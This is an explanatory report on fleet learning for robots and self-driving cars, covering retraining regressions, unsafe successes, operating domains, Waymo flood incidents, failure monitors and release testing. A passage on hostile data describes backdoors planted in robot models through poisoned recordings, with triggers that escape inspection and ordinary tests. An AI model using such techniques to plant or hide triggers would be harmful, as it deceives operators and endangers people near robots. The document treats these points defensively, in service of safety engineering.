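| Method | Restocking (4 tasks) | Long tasks (4) | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
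| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying, older data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, with fleet practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The gain on long tasks is large, but the scores are not success rates, because evaluators scored each step separately and gave half credit for a minor imperfection or a single retry. The tea task, for example, scored 0.89. If it had six steps, each graded only pass or fail, and the robot had a 0.89 chance of passing each one, it would complete all six only about half the time.

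### Using failures to choose what to copy

The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* needs only a success or failure label for each attempt, with no critic and, after the initial training, no human corrections. The policy copies successful attempts, and the failures determine which parts it practises most.

Suppose a robot fails to push a charger into a socket. The software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar stretches, allowing for some difference in speed, and picks the ten closest. It adds a second of movement on either side and makes those segments more likely to appear in training. The weight of each piece of successful movement follows

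w(new) = 0.88 · w(old) + overlap,

where overlap measures how much of the piece lies inside the segments just picked. Repeated failures at the socket therefore lead to more practice with sockets, and the emphasis fades once the failures stop. The policy never copies the failed movements.

The researchers ran 120 test attempts per task. The success rate for charging a phone rose from 60.0% to 97.5% with 16 robots, and the rate for assembling a stool rose from 81.7% to 93.3% with 32. The rate for packing a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots, which completed 9,834 attempts in one day.

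### When retraining makes the robot worse

The same study contains some of the best evidence that the data loop can do harm. All the versions below started from the same policy for packing a phone.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% |
| 96 robots | 98.3% |
| 16 robots | 86.7% |
| 8 robots | 70.8% |
| 4 robots | 50.8% |
| 16 robots, sampling all successes equally | 64.2% |
| 16 robots, without the extra second on either side | 57.5% |
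| 16 robots, new policy sent out every 100 training steps instead of 500 | 75.0% |

The success rate also fell for stool assembly with eight robots, from 81.7% to 75.0%, and for phone charging with two robots, from 60.0% to 40.0%. Each rate comes from only 120 attempts, so the smaller drops could be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the drops to 40.0%, 50.8%, 57.5% and 64.2%. RECAP also finished below the starting policy on phone packing, at 75.0%, although the researchers ran only one round of RECAP, which is designed for several.

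The 64.2% result is the most surprising, because copying one's own successes sounds harmless. The study even includes a proof that it should help, which rests on the relation

∇J = J · E[∇ log p(τ) | success].

Here J is the success rate and p(τ) is the probability that the policy produces attempt τ. Making successful attempts more likely moves the policy in the direction that raises J. But the proof covers one very small update using the current policy's attempts, whereas the real system made many updates using stored attempts, including some from older policies.

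The stored data was probably also unbalanced. During the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. A store of only successes therefore holds little data from the places where the policy most needs to improve. A driving company that kept only trouble-free trips would likewise have little data from its worst junctions.

A fleet's size therefore doesn't guarantee improvement, and neither does a method that worked on a larger fleet. Settings that would look like minor engineering choices to an outsider, such as one extra second of context, made the difference between a gain and a loss. Makers should treat every retrained policy as possibly worse than the old one, even if they trained it entirely on successes.

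### What a success score leaves out

Suppose a robot makes tea twice. The first run goes smoothly. In the second, the robot knocks the kettle and splashes hot water where a hand had been a moment earlier, then steadies itself and serves the tea. If the operator marks both runs as successes, both get a score of 1, and training can reinforce the movements that caused the splash. Selecting segments that resemble failures could increase the emphasis on the second run, because a near miss looks a lot like the start of an accident. Some of those segments will contain useful recoveries and others will contain luck, and the score can't be used to tell them apart.

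A careful definition of success can catch some of this. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a robot arranging flowers fails if it moves the vase by more than two centimetres, and one assembling a stool fails if it pokes the table. But the listed criteria don't limit force or mention people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety.

Their reward also favours speed. They multiply it by 0.9999 for each control step before success, at 30 steps a second, so an earlier success earns a larger reward. Their policy finished the long tasks about 24 seconds sooner than the copied one, and that saving of 720 steps raises the reward for a success by about 7%. Training would therefore favour a rushed method that failed 5% of the time over a slower one that never failed, and a spill along the way would not reduce the reward.

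Unsafe successes are common in tests designed to find them. *SafeStage* (2026) gave four robot models tasks with explicit safety requirements. The models completed about a third of attempts, and 70.84% of those successes broke a requirement. One of the four, π0.5, is the model that both *SOP* and Wang and colleagues started from. It completed more tasks than some of the others but more often left objects in an unsafe or unstable position. Adding one form of safety instruction barely helped, and 69.98% of successes were still unsafe. The benchmark's tasks are probably more hazardous than ordinary chores, so these percentages don't predict how often successes would be unsafe in a kitchen.

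Raising a robot's success rate should prevent some harm by itself, because a robot that reliably grips a glass drops fewer glasses. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that robots broke safety rules far more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. But a higher success rate does nothing about harm during successful attempts, which makes up a larger share of the total as failures become rare.

### Putting a cost on harm

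The usual remedy is to score harm separately. *SafeDojo* (2026) gives the standard form for a vision-language-action model: maximise the expected task reward Jʳ while keeping the expected safety cost Jᶜ at or below a budget d. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, perhaps for excessive force or for coming too close to a person. A common way to train such a policy is to maximise

Jʳ − λ(Jᶜ − d),

raising the penalty λ while the policy is over budget and lowering it when there is room to spare.

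Results so far are encouraging. In simulated household tasks, *SafeVLA* (2025) cut total safety cost by about 84% compared with the leading earlier method, with slightly better task success. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a critic that estimates from camera images whether the robot can still avoid a safety violation. Training focuses on the task while the robot can, and on returning to safety when it is close to losing that ability. Across five benchmarks, this cut safety cost by 57% on average, and task success was 0.13 higher than with *SafeVLA*.

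A limit on average cost still permits rare disasters. With d = 0.1, a robot can stay within the limit by completing 99 attempts with zero cost and one with a cost of 10. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the main training methods of this kind don't guarantee safety on any single run. *VLSA* (2025) points out that a penalty used in training doesn't enforce anything once the robot is working. Training can make dangerous movements rarer, but a separate limit on what the robot may do is needed to stop the rest.

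A low safety cost can also be misleading, because a policy can lower its cost simply by getting less done (*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, 2026). The same study used a general vision-language model to warn of danger in a simulated racing task, and found that the model's warning signal didn't rise before collisions. *ShieldVLA* also relies on a vision-language model, instead of human labels, to score safety. If that model can't recognise a dangerous grip, the policy won't learn to avoid one.

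Robot makers could start more simply, by having operators mark successes that involved a spill, a hard knock or a near miss. The operators in the AgiBot studies already judge every attempt. The robot's force records would reveal some cases the operators missed. Engineers could then exclude those episodes from the examples the robot learns to copy, or penalize them in training. This would be harder in homes, where nobody is employed to judge each attempt and an owner may notice only that the robot finished the task.

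### Losing old skills

Training a policy on new data can make it worse at tasks it had already learned. Engineers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. For example, retraining a fleet on a month of dishwasher data might make every robot worse on stairs.

The best recent evidence is more reassuring than expected. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on one simulated task after another, without returning to earlier ones. They measured how far success on the earlier tasks fell and how well the models did on tasks they had never trained on.

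| Training method | Forgetting score | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with small updates | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Copying demonstrations instead | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without the limit on updates | 40.9 | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a much smaller model | 11.4 | 0.0% |

Copying a demonstrator raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, even if the policy had almost ruled it out, which can force large changes. Reinforcement learning from its own attempts adjusts the odds among movements the policy already tries, so the policy changes more gradually. Low-rank adaptation limits the updates by freezing each large table of numbers W₀ and training only a correction BA, where B and A are much thinner tables. In one model, this left about 100 million numbers to train out of 7 billion. The protection required the combination of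 a large model, small updates and learning from the policy's own attempts.

Not every form of reinforcement learning prevents forgetting. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes "catastrophic initial unlearning" when training begins with an unreliable critic, and adds a warm-up stage to steady it. Wang and colleagues also use a critic, but train it on older data first. They draw about half of each training batch from that data, and during fleet practice they don't change the part of the policy that interprets images and language.

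These results don't establish whether working robots will forget skills when they are retrained. The AgiBot fleets kept practising every task they were scored on, so their scores don't show what happens to a skill that drops out of use. *SOP* lists how to keep learning new skills without forgetting old ones as an open question. Hu and colleagues measured task success in simulation, and a robot could go on succeeding at a task while losing a cautious habit, such as slowing down near a hand. Fleet operators would need to keep examples of rare but important behaviour in the training mix, including for jobs no customer has requested lately.

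### Bad and hostile data

Even accurate recordings can be poor training examples. Of the six people who operated robots remotely in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one packed the phone correctly in 5 of 20 attempts, while two others each succeeded in 19. A system that treats all human movements as equally good will also learn from the operator who usually failed. Tesla faced the same problem with ordinary drivers. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), the company had people grade clips and chose those that resembled the driving of a five-star Uber driver.

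Hardware and software faults can also corrupt the data. The 96-robot study ran its policy on remote servers, and 22 robots had faults during the run. If a robot's software restarts at the wrong moment, it can receive a movement command the server computed for an earlier scene. The robot might carry out that command, or training might pair it with the wrong images, and neither would raise an error. The researchers tagged every message with the identity of the process that sent it and discarded any whose tag didn't match.

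Deliberate tampering is harder to detect. An attacker who can add recordings to the training set may be able to plant a backdoor, which makes the policy behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular object or phrase, appears. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) cites research on such backdoors in robot models, including one that leaves the recorded actions clean. Checking the movements for oddities might not reveal such an attack, and ordinary tests could miss it too because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

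A robot fleet is more exposed to tampering than a company's own test cars, because its machines sit in homes and workplaces where strangers can handle them and stage what they record. Makers can verify which robot sent each recording, cap the share of training data from any one robot or customer, and keep the source of every example so they can remove it later. Deleting a recording doesn't undo the training, so makers also need to keep a policy from before the suspect data arrived and the clean data to retrain it.

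## Setting limits on where the machine may act and noticing when conditions change

Even a carefully trained fleet is exposed to changes that happen after its training data was recorded. A defence against one kind of change may not protect against another.

| What changes | Driving example | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| The place | A car trained in Phoenix meets snow in Denver. | A robot moves to a kitchen with higher worktops. |
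| The objects | A tumbleweed the size of a car rolls across the road. | A supplier replaces cardboard boxes with slippery plastic bags. |
| The rules | A police officer holds back traffic at a green light. | A warehouse decides to keep boxes of batteries on a separate shelf. |
| The hardware | A company installs its driving software in a different car. | A technician replaces a worn gripper with a softer one. |
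| People's behaviour | Pedestrians learn that robotaxis give way, and step out more often. | Workers learn that the robot stops for them, and start reaching past its arms. |

A new place or object usually changes what the cameras record, so software may detect it, but a rule can change without any visible sign. The box of batteries may look the same as it did yesterday but belong on a different shelf today. In π(A | o), o is then the same but the best A has changed. Monitoring the images can't reveal this, so someone has to tell the robot. On the road, rules can change from one moment to the next. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

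Changes in people's behaviour may be the hardest to notice, because they are gradual and the machine causes them. If a robot always stops in time, workers might come a little closer to it each week, without anything looking new on a given day.

### How Waymo enters a new city

Self-driving companies limit how many of these changes a car can encounter. They define an operating domain and keep the car within it. The domain states the places, conditions and tasks in which a machine may act by itself. In driving, the full term is operational design domain. One might cover certain streets in Phoenix at up to 45 miles an hour, in dry weather or light rain. The company then widens the domain in steps, by city, road type or weather.

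Waymo begins in a new city with a small fleet that is closed to the public. Specialists first drive the cars manually to give the software context about the city (Waymo, 2023). The cars then drive themselves while specialists on board flag anything unusual about the area, and engineers test the software in a virtual replica of the city. The company compares the car's driving with a proven baseline and refines the software where it finds local differences. Waymo (2025) says it finds fewer of these differences with each new city. They can include climate and road rules (Waymo, 2022), so a country where people drive on the other side of the road would need more work than another American city.

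In San Diego, Waymo took less than four months to complete the last steps towards opening its service to everyone. In early July 2026 it was about to remove the human supervisors there (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By September it was gradually admitting the public (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) announced on 14 October that anyone with the app could hail a ride. Two weeks later, San Diego was among five places due to share nearly 250 square miles of new territory (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

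New hardware goes through some of the same steps. Waymo has been testing its driving system in the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a specialist aboard before the car drives without one. When the company brought a new generation of hardware to San Francisco in 2021, it ran simulations and closed-course tests, then drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles with specialists ready to take over (Waymo, 2022).

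Widening the domain to include snow requires different evidence. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes driving tens of thousands of miles in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, testing loss of grip on ice at closed courses, and simulating rare storms. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts the car's speed and braking when it detects less grip. Even after approval, Waymo sets rules for which local conditions cars may operate in. Tens of thousands of miles should be enough to find common problems but far too few to measure how often serious crashes happen. The case for driving in snow therefore depends heavily on the simulations being accurate.

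### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

A storm exposed a gap in this method less than two months after Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, the car detected possibly impassable water, slowed down and drove on. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

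The car had detected the hazard, so the fault was in how it responded. According to Waymo's filing, the defect occurs only on faster roads. Two months earlier, Waymo had presented a simulator that could generate scenes its fleet had never encountered, including a flooded suburban cul-de-sac. But simulating a flood on a quiet street may not reveal a fault that depends on speed.

Waymo responded the same day by shrinking the domain, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, all of which already had these limits.

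A month later the limits failed in Atlanta, which flooded before the weather service had sent a flash flood advisory, one of the signals Waymo uses. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reports that one of its staff rode in a Waymo that got stuck three times, first in a flooded church car park where it was trying to pull over for safety. Waymo didn't answer the paper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

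Waymo paused service in Atlanta and three other cities, while service in San Antonio remained suspended. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* that the company also took its cars off freeways nationwide while it updated the software for floods and construction zones. Service in San Antonio resumed in September with faster weather alerts and better flood detection, after the cars drove there for a few weeks without customers, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

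Flooding caused trouble again in November, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived, because of the forecast and official advice to avoid nonessential travel (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing service early is a sensible use of an operating domain, but it works only when a warning comes before the hazard. Otherwise the car has to recognise immediately that it has left its domain and respond safely.

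### Limits for a robot that takes spoken instructions

A robotaxi always has the same task, so its domain can concentrate on where and when it drives. A general-purpose robot can get a new task with every instruction, so its maker can list what it may physically do and have it refuse or ask about everything else. A list of banned requests wouldn't be enough, since people can word a dangerous request in endless ways, often without realising that it is dangerous.

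For an invented humanoid that weighs 70 kilograms and moves boxes around a warehouse, the domain might look like this.

| | Allowed | Outside the domain | How the robot checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fetching, carrying, stacking and scanning | Everything else, including cleaning and repairs | Software compares each planned step with the list |
| Objects | Closed boxes with a barcode on the site's list | Open, leaking or unlabelled items, glass, batteries | Barcode scan before lifting |
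| Loads | Up to 12 kg below chest height, or 6 kg above it | Anything heavier, or contents that shift | Force sensors during the first centimetre of the lift |
| People nearby | Trained staff, at least 2 metres away while it carries a load | Visitors or children anywhere in the aisle | Distance sensors and staff badges |
| Floors | Dry, level concrete on the site map | Ramps, wet patches, cables, the edge of a loading dock | Site map, cameras and slip sensors in the feet |
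| Forbidden instructions | None, whoever gives them | Touching a person, climbing, driving a vehicle, opening an electrical panel, ignoring a limit | Software checks the planned action, not just the wording |

Suppose a supervisor says "Clear aisle 4" when the aisle contains eleven boxes, a leaking drum and a worker kneeling beside three of the boxes. The software divides the job into steps and checks each one. The robot can move eight boxes, must leave the other three until the worker has gone, and should report the drum. If someone comes within two metres while the robot is carrying a box, freezing would leave it holding up to 12 kilograms. The domain therefore needs to include a fallback, such as lowering the box onto the nearest clear surface and then standing still.

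Limits also interact, so the table sets a lower weight limit above chest height. Waymo's San Antonio failure also involved a combination of conditions, water and a fast road. A domain that limits each condition separately can include situations where several conditions are borderline at once.

Some of the checks should be independent of the model that moves the arms. If that model misidentifies a battery pack as a box of paper, it may also wrongly classify the pack as allowed, whereas a barcode scanner wouldn't make the same mistake. Homes have few barcodes and no site map, so a household robot would need a much shorter list of tasks for similar confidence.

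The maker could widen this domain the way Waymo widens its own. The robot might begin in one aisle at night, then work there during the day, then move to a second building. Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause if performance drops.

### How far robot models fall outside their training conditions

LIBERO, the most widely reported benchmark for VLAs, tests a simulated arm on tasks with household objects, and several models score above 97%. Kadam and Parsa review two sets of tests that alter the benchmark slightly.

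LIBERO-PRO moved objects slightly from their training positions. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, which are above 90% on the standard benchmark, fell to 0%. The newer π0.5 did better, but succeeded only 38% of the time on one group of tasks. In LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera viewpoint or starting pose cut success from about 95% to below 30%. Lighting changes did less damage to the stronger models.

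Many models also largely ignored the instruction. A model that infers the task from the scene will do the same thing however the instruction is worded, so a high score after rewording can be misleading. Adding a prohibition such as "never lift glass" to the robot's prompt also does little if the model largely ignores the prompt.

These tests were simulated, and part of the drop comes from training on a fixed set of layouts that a model can memorise. Broader training helps. In experiments with π0.5, data from other robots and environments was important for success in unfamiliar homes, while web data had no statistically significant effect on overall success. With RT-1, an earlier robot model, variety in the data mattered more than volume, and a thousand robots in near-identical warehouses would collect a lot of data with little variety.

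The hypothetical humanoid's operating domain should therefore also specify where its cameras are mounted and its starting pose for each task. Refitting a camera at a slightly different angle may disrupt the policy more than moving the robot to another building.

### Noticing trouble as it begins

Written limits won't cover every situation, so robots also need software that detects trouble while they work. Most methods score how unfamiliar or risky each moment is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

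An ensemble is a group of policies that engineers train separately for the same job. When the policies choose very different movements, the scene is probably unfamiliar. A simple measure of their disagreement is

u(o) = (1/K) Σ ‖aₖ − ā‖²,

where aₖ is the movement chosen by policy k, ā is the average of all K movements, and the sum runs over the K policies. The score can be high when there is no danger, for instance if one policy would go left around a chair and another right. It can also be low because the policies share a blind spot.

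Another method trains a network to reconstruct familiar camera images or predict the next ones, and a large error suggests that the scene is new. But a new poster on the wall may produce a larger error than a small puddle on the floor. A failure classifier addresses danger more directly by learning from recordings what usually comes before a failure. However, it needs examples of failure and may miss a kind that has never happened before.

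*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Sirius-Fleet that combines these ideas. A network trained on robot video predicts several versions of the next few moments as compressed summaries of the images. A classifier estimates whether these predicted versions lead to failure, and a second program measures their distance from clusters of familiar scenes. When the system predicts trouble, it alerts a human, who can watch or take over. The researchers then use the new records to retrain the policy and the monitor.

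On ten tasks with a real robot arm, the policy's unaided success rate rose from 25.0% to 71.5% over three rounds. With the monitor and human help, the success rate in the third round was 96.3%. On five simulated tasks, Sirius-Fleet outperformed three older monitors, which either requested help too often or let the success rate fall because their thresholds were fixed. Only five people served as operators, and the tasks were slow enough for a person to correct mistakes easily.

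Sirius-Fleet learns to recognize failure from the moments just before humans took over, so it can miss dangers that the operators overlooked, just as a takeover trigger can.

### Choosing a threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. Engineers collect n successful runs, note the highest risk score in each, and sort those scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

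k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the false-alarm rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new successful run will then set off an alarm at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the original 99, so it can fail when conditions change. It also doesn't limit missed failures, so even a monitor that gave every run a random score would satisfy it.

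Sirius-Fleet similarly sets its threshold for unfamiliar scenes as a percentile of distances in familiar data. The fitted curve lowers the threshold from about the 94.5th percentile for a robot that rarely needs help to about the 78th for one that needs constant help. By design, the share of familiar scenes beyond the threshold rises from about one in 18 to roughly one in five.

Such rates may be tolerable for one robot but not for a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 robots each carry out 300 tasks a day, one task in 1,000 is heading for failure, and an operator needs two minutes to deal with each alarm. Each day, 300 of the fleet's 300,000 tasks would be heading for failure. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but catches fewer failures, as in these invented figures.

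| False-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Operator hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 270 (90%) | 14,985 | 1.8% | 509 |
| 1% | 225 (75%) | 2,997 | 7.0% | 107 |
| 0.1% | 150 (50%) | 300 | 33.3% | 15 |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the company would need more than 60 operators on eight-hour shifts, and about 98 of every 100 alarms would be false because successful tasks are so much more common than failures. Operators might well start dismissing alarms without looking properly. With a 0.1% rate, two people could handle the work, but half the failures would go unnoticed. Improving the policy raises the share of alarms that are false, since a fleet with only 30 failures a day would still produce nearly as many false alarms.

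Alarms also tend to arrive together. If a supplier changes its packaging, robots at every site may call for help on the same morning, as Waymo's cars did during a San Francisco power cut. A robot could handle many alarms itself by slowing down or looking again from another angle, and call a person only if the score stayed high.

### How retraining can hide a problem

When a robot keeps failing at a job, people often stop giving it that job. The failures then disappear from the fleet's records even though nobody has fixed the problem.

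Suppose a warehouse robot succeeds with 98% of boxes and 60% of plastic bags, and bags make up 10% of its work. Its overall success rate is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

The staff get tired of picking up dropped bags and start carrying most bags themselves. Bags now make up 1% of the robot's work, and its overall success rate rises to 97.6% with no change in the policy. Engineers then retrain it on records that contain far fewer bags, and its success rate with bags drops to 40%. The update looks harmless because the overall rate only falls to 97.4%, and the robot still seems to have improved since the start, when the rate was 94.2%.

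A narrower operating domain can have the same effect. Waymo was right to keep its cars away from roads at risk of flooding, but the restriction probably also reduces how often they encounter deep water. A fall in flood incidents could mean the software improved, or only that the cars encountered fewer floods. Monitors that learn from fleet data can have a similar problem. Sirius-Fleet's clusters of familiar scenes grow with each round of data, so a hazard that robots often pass without human intervention may come to count as familiar.

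Companies can reduce this risk by recording what their fleets didn't do, including refused instructions, closed roads and jobs that staff took back. They can also calculate success with a fixed mix of work,

S = Σ wₖsₖ,

where sₖ is the success rate for task type k and wₖ is that task's share of the work before anyone began avoiding it. If bags keep their original 10% share, the retrained robot scores 92.2% instead of 97.4%, and the decline becomes visible. With so few bags left in the daily records, engineers would need to stage extra bag-handling tests to measure that part of the score reliably.

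## Deciding whether a retrained model may be released

Suppose engineers retrain a robot to stop dropping plastic bags. The retrained robot may drop fewer bags but also swing its arm wider when someone is standing nearby. Self-driving companies look for side effects like this by testing each new version in a series of stages, called release gates, before the whole fleet receives it.

### The gates for a new driving model

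The tests usually run from cheap and artificial to expensive and real.

| Gate | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Engineers run the new version on situations that earlier versions handled badly. | Faults that no earlier version had |
| Closed-loop simulation | The new version drives many simulated miles among simulated traffic. | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
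| Closed course | A real car drives on private roads, where staff stage hazards. | Hazards nobody thought to stage |
| Supervised driving | The car drives on public roads with a specialist ready to take over. | Rare events |
| Safety review | Senior staff approve, restrict or reject the version. | Problems that left no trace in the results |
| Staged rollout | A small part of the fleet receives the version first. | Faults too rare to appear in a few cars |

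Engineers can find out what a takeover prevented by simulating the next moments as if the specialist had not intervened. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this method.

Test sets also change between releases, so a model may score better only because the scenarios got easier. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes scoring each candidate on collisions and serious injuries in simulated conflicts. The report on each candidate also shows which scenarios Waymo carried over from earlier releases and which it added.

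If a fault gets through all the gates, the company may be able to roll the fleet back to the previous version. In October 2021 Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to nearly 12,000 cars. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings and sudden braking, and Tesla rolled cars back to version 10.2 within about a day. The fault appeared so quickly that a smaller first group would probably have revealed it too.

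Rollback restores the old version's known faults, and it works only if that version still suits the robot. A policy trained with a hard gripper may be unsafe on a robot that has since received a soft one.

### Safety cases and Waymo's twelve criteria

A safety case explains why passing a given list of tests is enough, which the test results alone can't show. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes it as a formal account, with evidence, of how a company decides that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. The top claim might be that a robotaxi can carry passengers in Phoenix at night without unreasonable risk. Smaller claims support it, such as that the car detects pedestrians in dark clothing, and each of those needs evidence.

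The UL 4600 standard, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Developers have to argue that their evidence is sufficient, have someone independent assess the argument, and revisit the parts that a later change affects. The standard doesn't set a passing score or prescribe particular road tests. This flexibility suits new technology, but a company can still write a persuasive case around weak evidence.

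Waymo has published how it structures its release decisions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Crashes and injuries | Collision avoidance tests; predicted collision rates; the most severe situations; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; the worst plausible result of each software bug |
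| Everyday driving | Obeying road rules; not stopping or getting stranded where it causes trouble |
| Engineering | Hazard analysis; cybersecurity; checks that the system meets its requirements |
| Known and new risks | Tracking unresolved risks; monitoring the fleet after release |

To test collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares the car with a benchmark. One internal benchmark models an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, a stricter standard than the average motorist. To predict collision rates, Waymo combines real and simulated crashes and near misses, then compares the candidate with human drivers. It also compares the candidate with Waymo's earlier releases, because a new version could beat human drivers and still be worse than the one it replaces.

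The specialist responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a version with conditions, including a cap on the fleet's total mileage, a share of that mileage for each city and a schedule for the rollout. The board doesn't combine the twelve results into one score. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release.

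Waymo doesn't publish the targets for the twelve criteria, so outsiders can see what it measures but not how good a result has to be. Its safety case also has reviewers who don't run the tests, but they work for Waymo.

Waymo applies this analysis to "safety-relevant software updates", new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Since retraining can have side effects on any behavior, a robot maker should treat every retrained policy as safety-relevant until tests suggest otherwise.

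### A new policy every 50 training steps

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang and colleagues released policies differently, with no safety test between training and delivery. Their training computer sent a new policy to all 16 AgiBot robots every 50 training steps, and each robot loaded it between attempts. The median delivery took 38 seconds, and 99% took no more than 55.

That was a reasonable choice for a supervised trial in which the robots repeated eight known tasks and operators could take over when an attempt went wrong. Frequent updates also help the method learn, because the robots soon try out what training has changed and reveal the model's latest mistakes.

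Updating robots that work among the public on the same schedule would leave no time to test each version. Running 120 trials of a three-minute task takes six robot-hours, or more than 20 minutes if all 16 robots work without a pause. By then the training computer may have replaced the version under test. A dangerous change could also reach every home before anyone reported the first accident. And the robot's movements might change during the day, so a person who learned in the morning how much room it needed could misjudge it by the afternoon.

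Delivering updates faster isn't always better for learning either. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reported poor phone-packing results with updates every 100 steps. Success was 86.7% with updates every 500 steps and 80.0% with updates every 1,500, a difference that could be due to chance.

Makers can let some robots learn faster than others. They could let a supervised group learn quickly, then freeze one version of the model, test it and release only that version to customers.

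### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a robot completes n trials without harming anyone. If its true chance of harm per trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, called the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3/n.

The earlier example of 1,000 robots doing 300 tasks a day each shows why the size of the test matters.

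| Trials with no harm | 95% upper bound | Daily harmful events at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 900 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 30 |

The true failure rate could be far lower than the upper bound, but the test doesn't show that it is. For example, the best phone-packing policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* failed twice in 120 trials. The study's statistical method gives a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 5.9% for the true failure rate, so the 98.3% success rate is compatible with about one failure in 17 attempts. That may be acceptable for a robot packing phones, but it wouldn't be for one handling a pan of hot oil.

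Small tests are also poor at detecting regressions. An update that cuts the success rate from 98% to 96% doubles the failure rate, but engineers would need about 1,100 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

Frequent retraining also gives unsafe models more chances to pass by luck. A robot that causes harm in 2.5% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 120 trials without causing harm. If engineers test up to 20 equally dangerous versions and release the first one that passes, they have about a 63% chance of releasing one of them. They should therefore decide in advance how many candidates they may test, and require more trials of each if that number is larger.

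The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Thirty thousand trials at one workbench provide little evidence that the robot is safe elsewhere.

### RAND's mileage argument and the Bayesian replies

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

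That distance no longer looks impossible, since Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles. But RAND's calculation assumes that the car's death rate stays constant, and Waymo drove those miles with many software versions.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reply that assessors know something about a car before its first road test. For instance, they may have thoroughly checked its emergency braking system. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results.

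RAND's 95% confidence means that a car worse than the target would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. Bayesian confidence of 95% instead means that the car has a 95% probability of meeting the target, given the record and the earlier knowledge.

Assessors rarely know enough to specify a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues ask them for a single judgement, the probability θ that the rate is already below some very low goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that judgement. For a record without failures, the amount of testing needed to reach confidence c that the rate is below p is roughly

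n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

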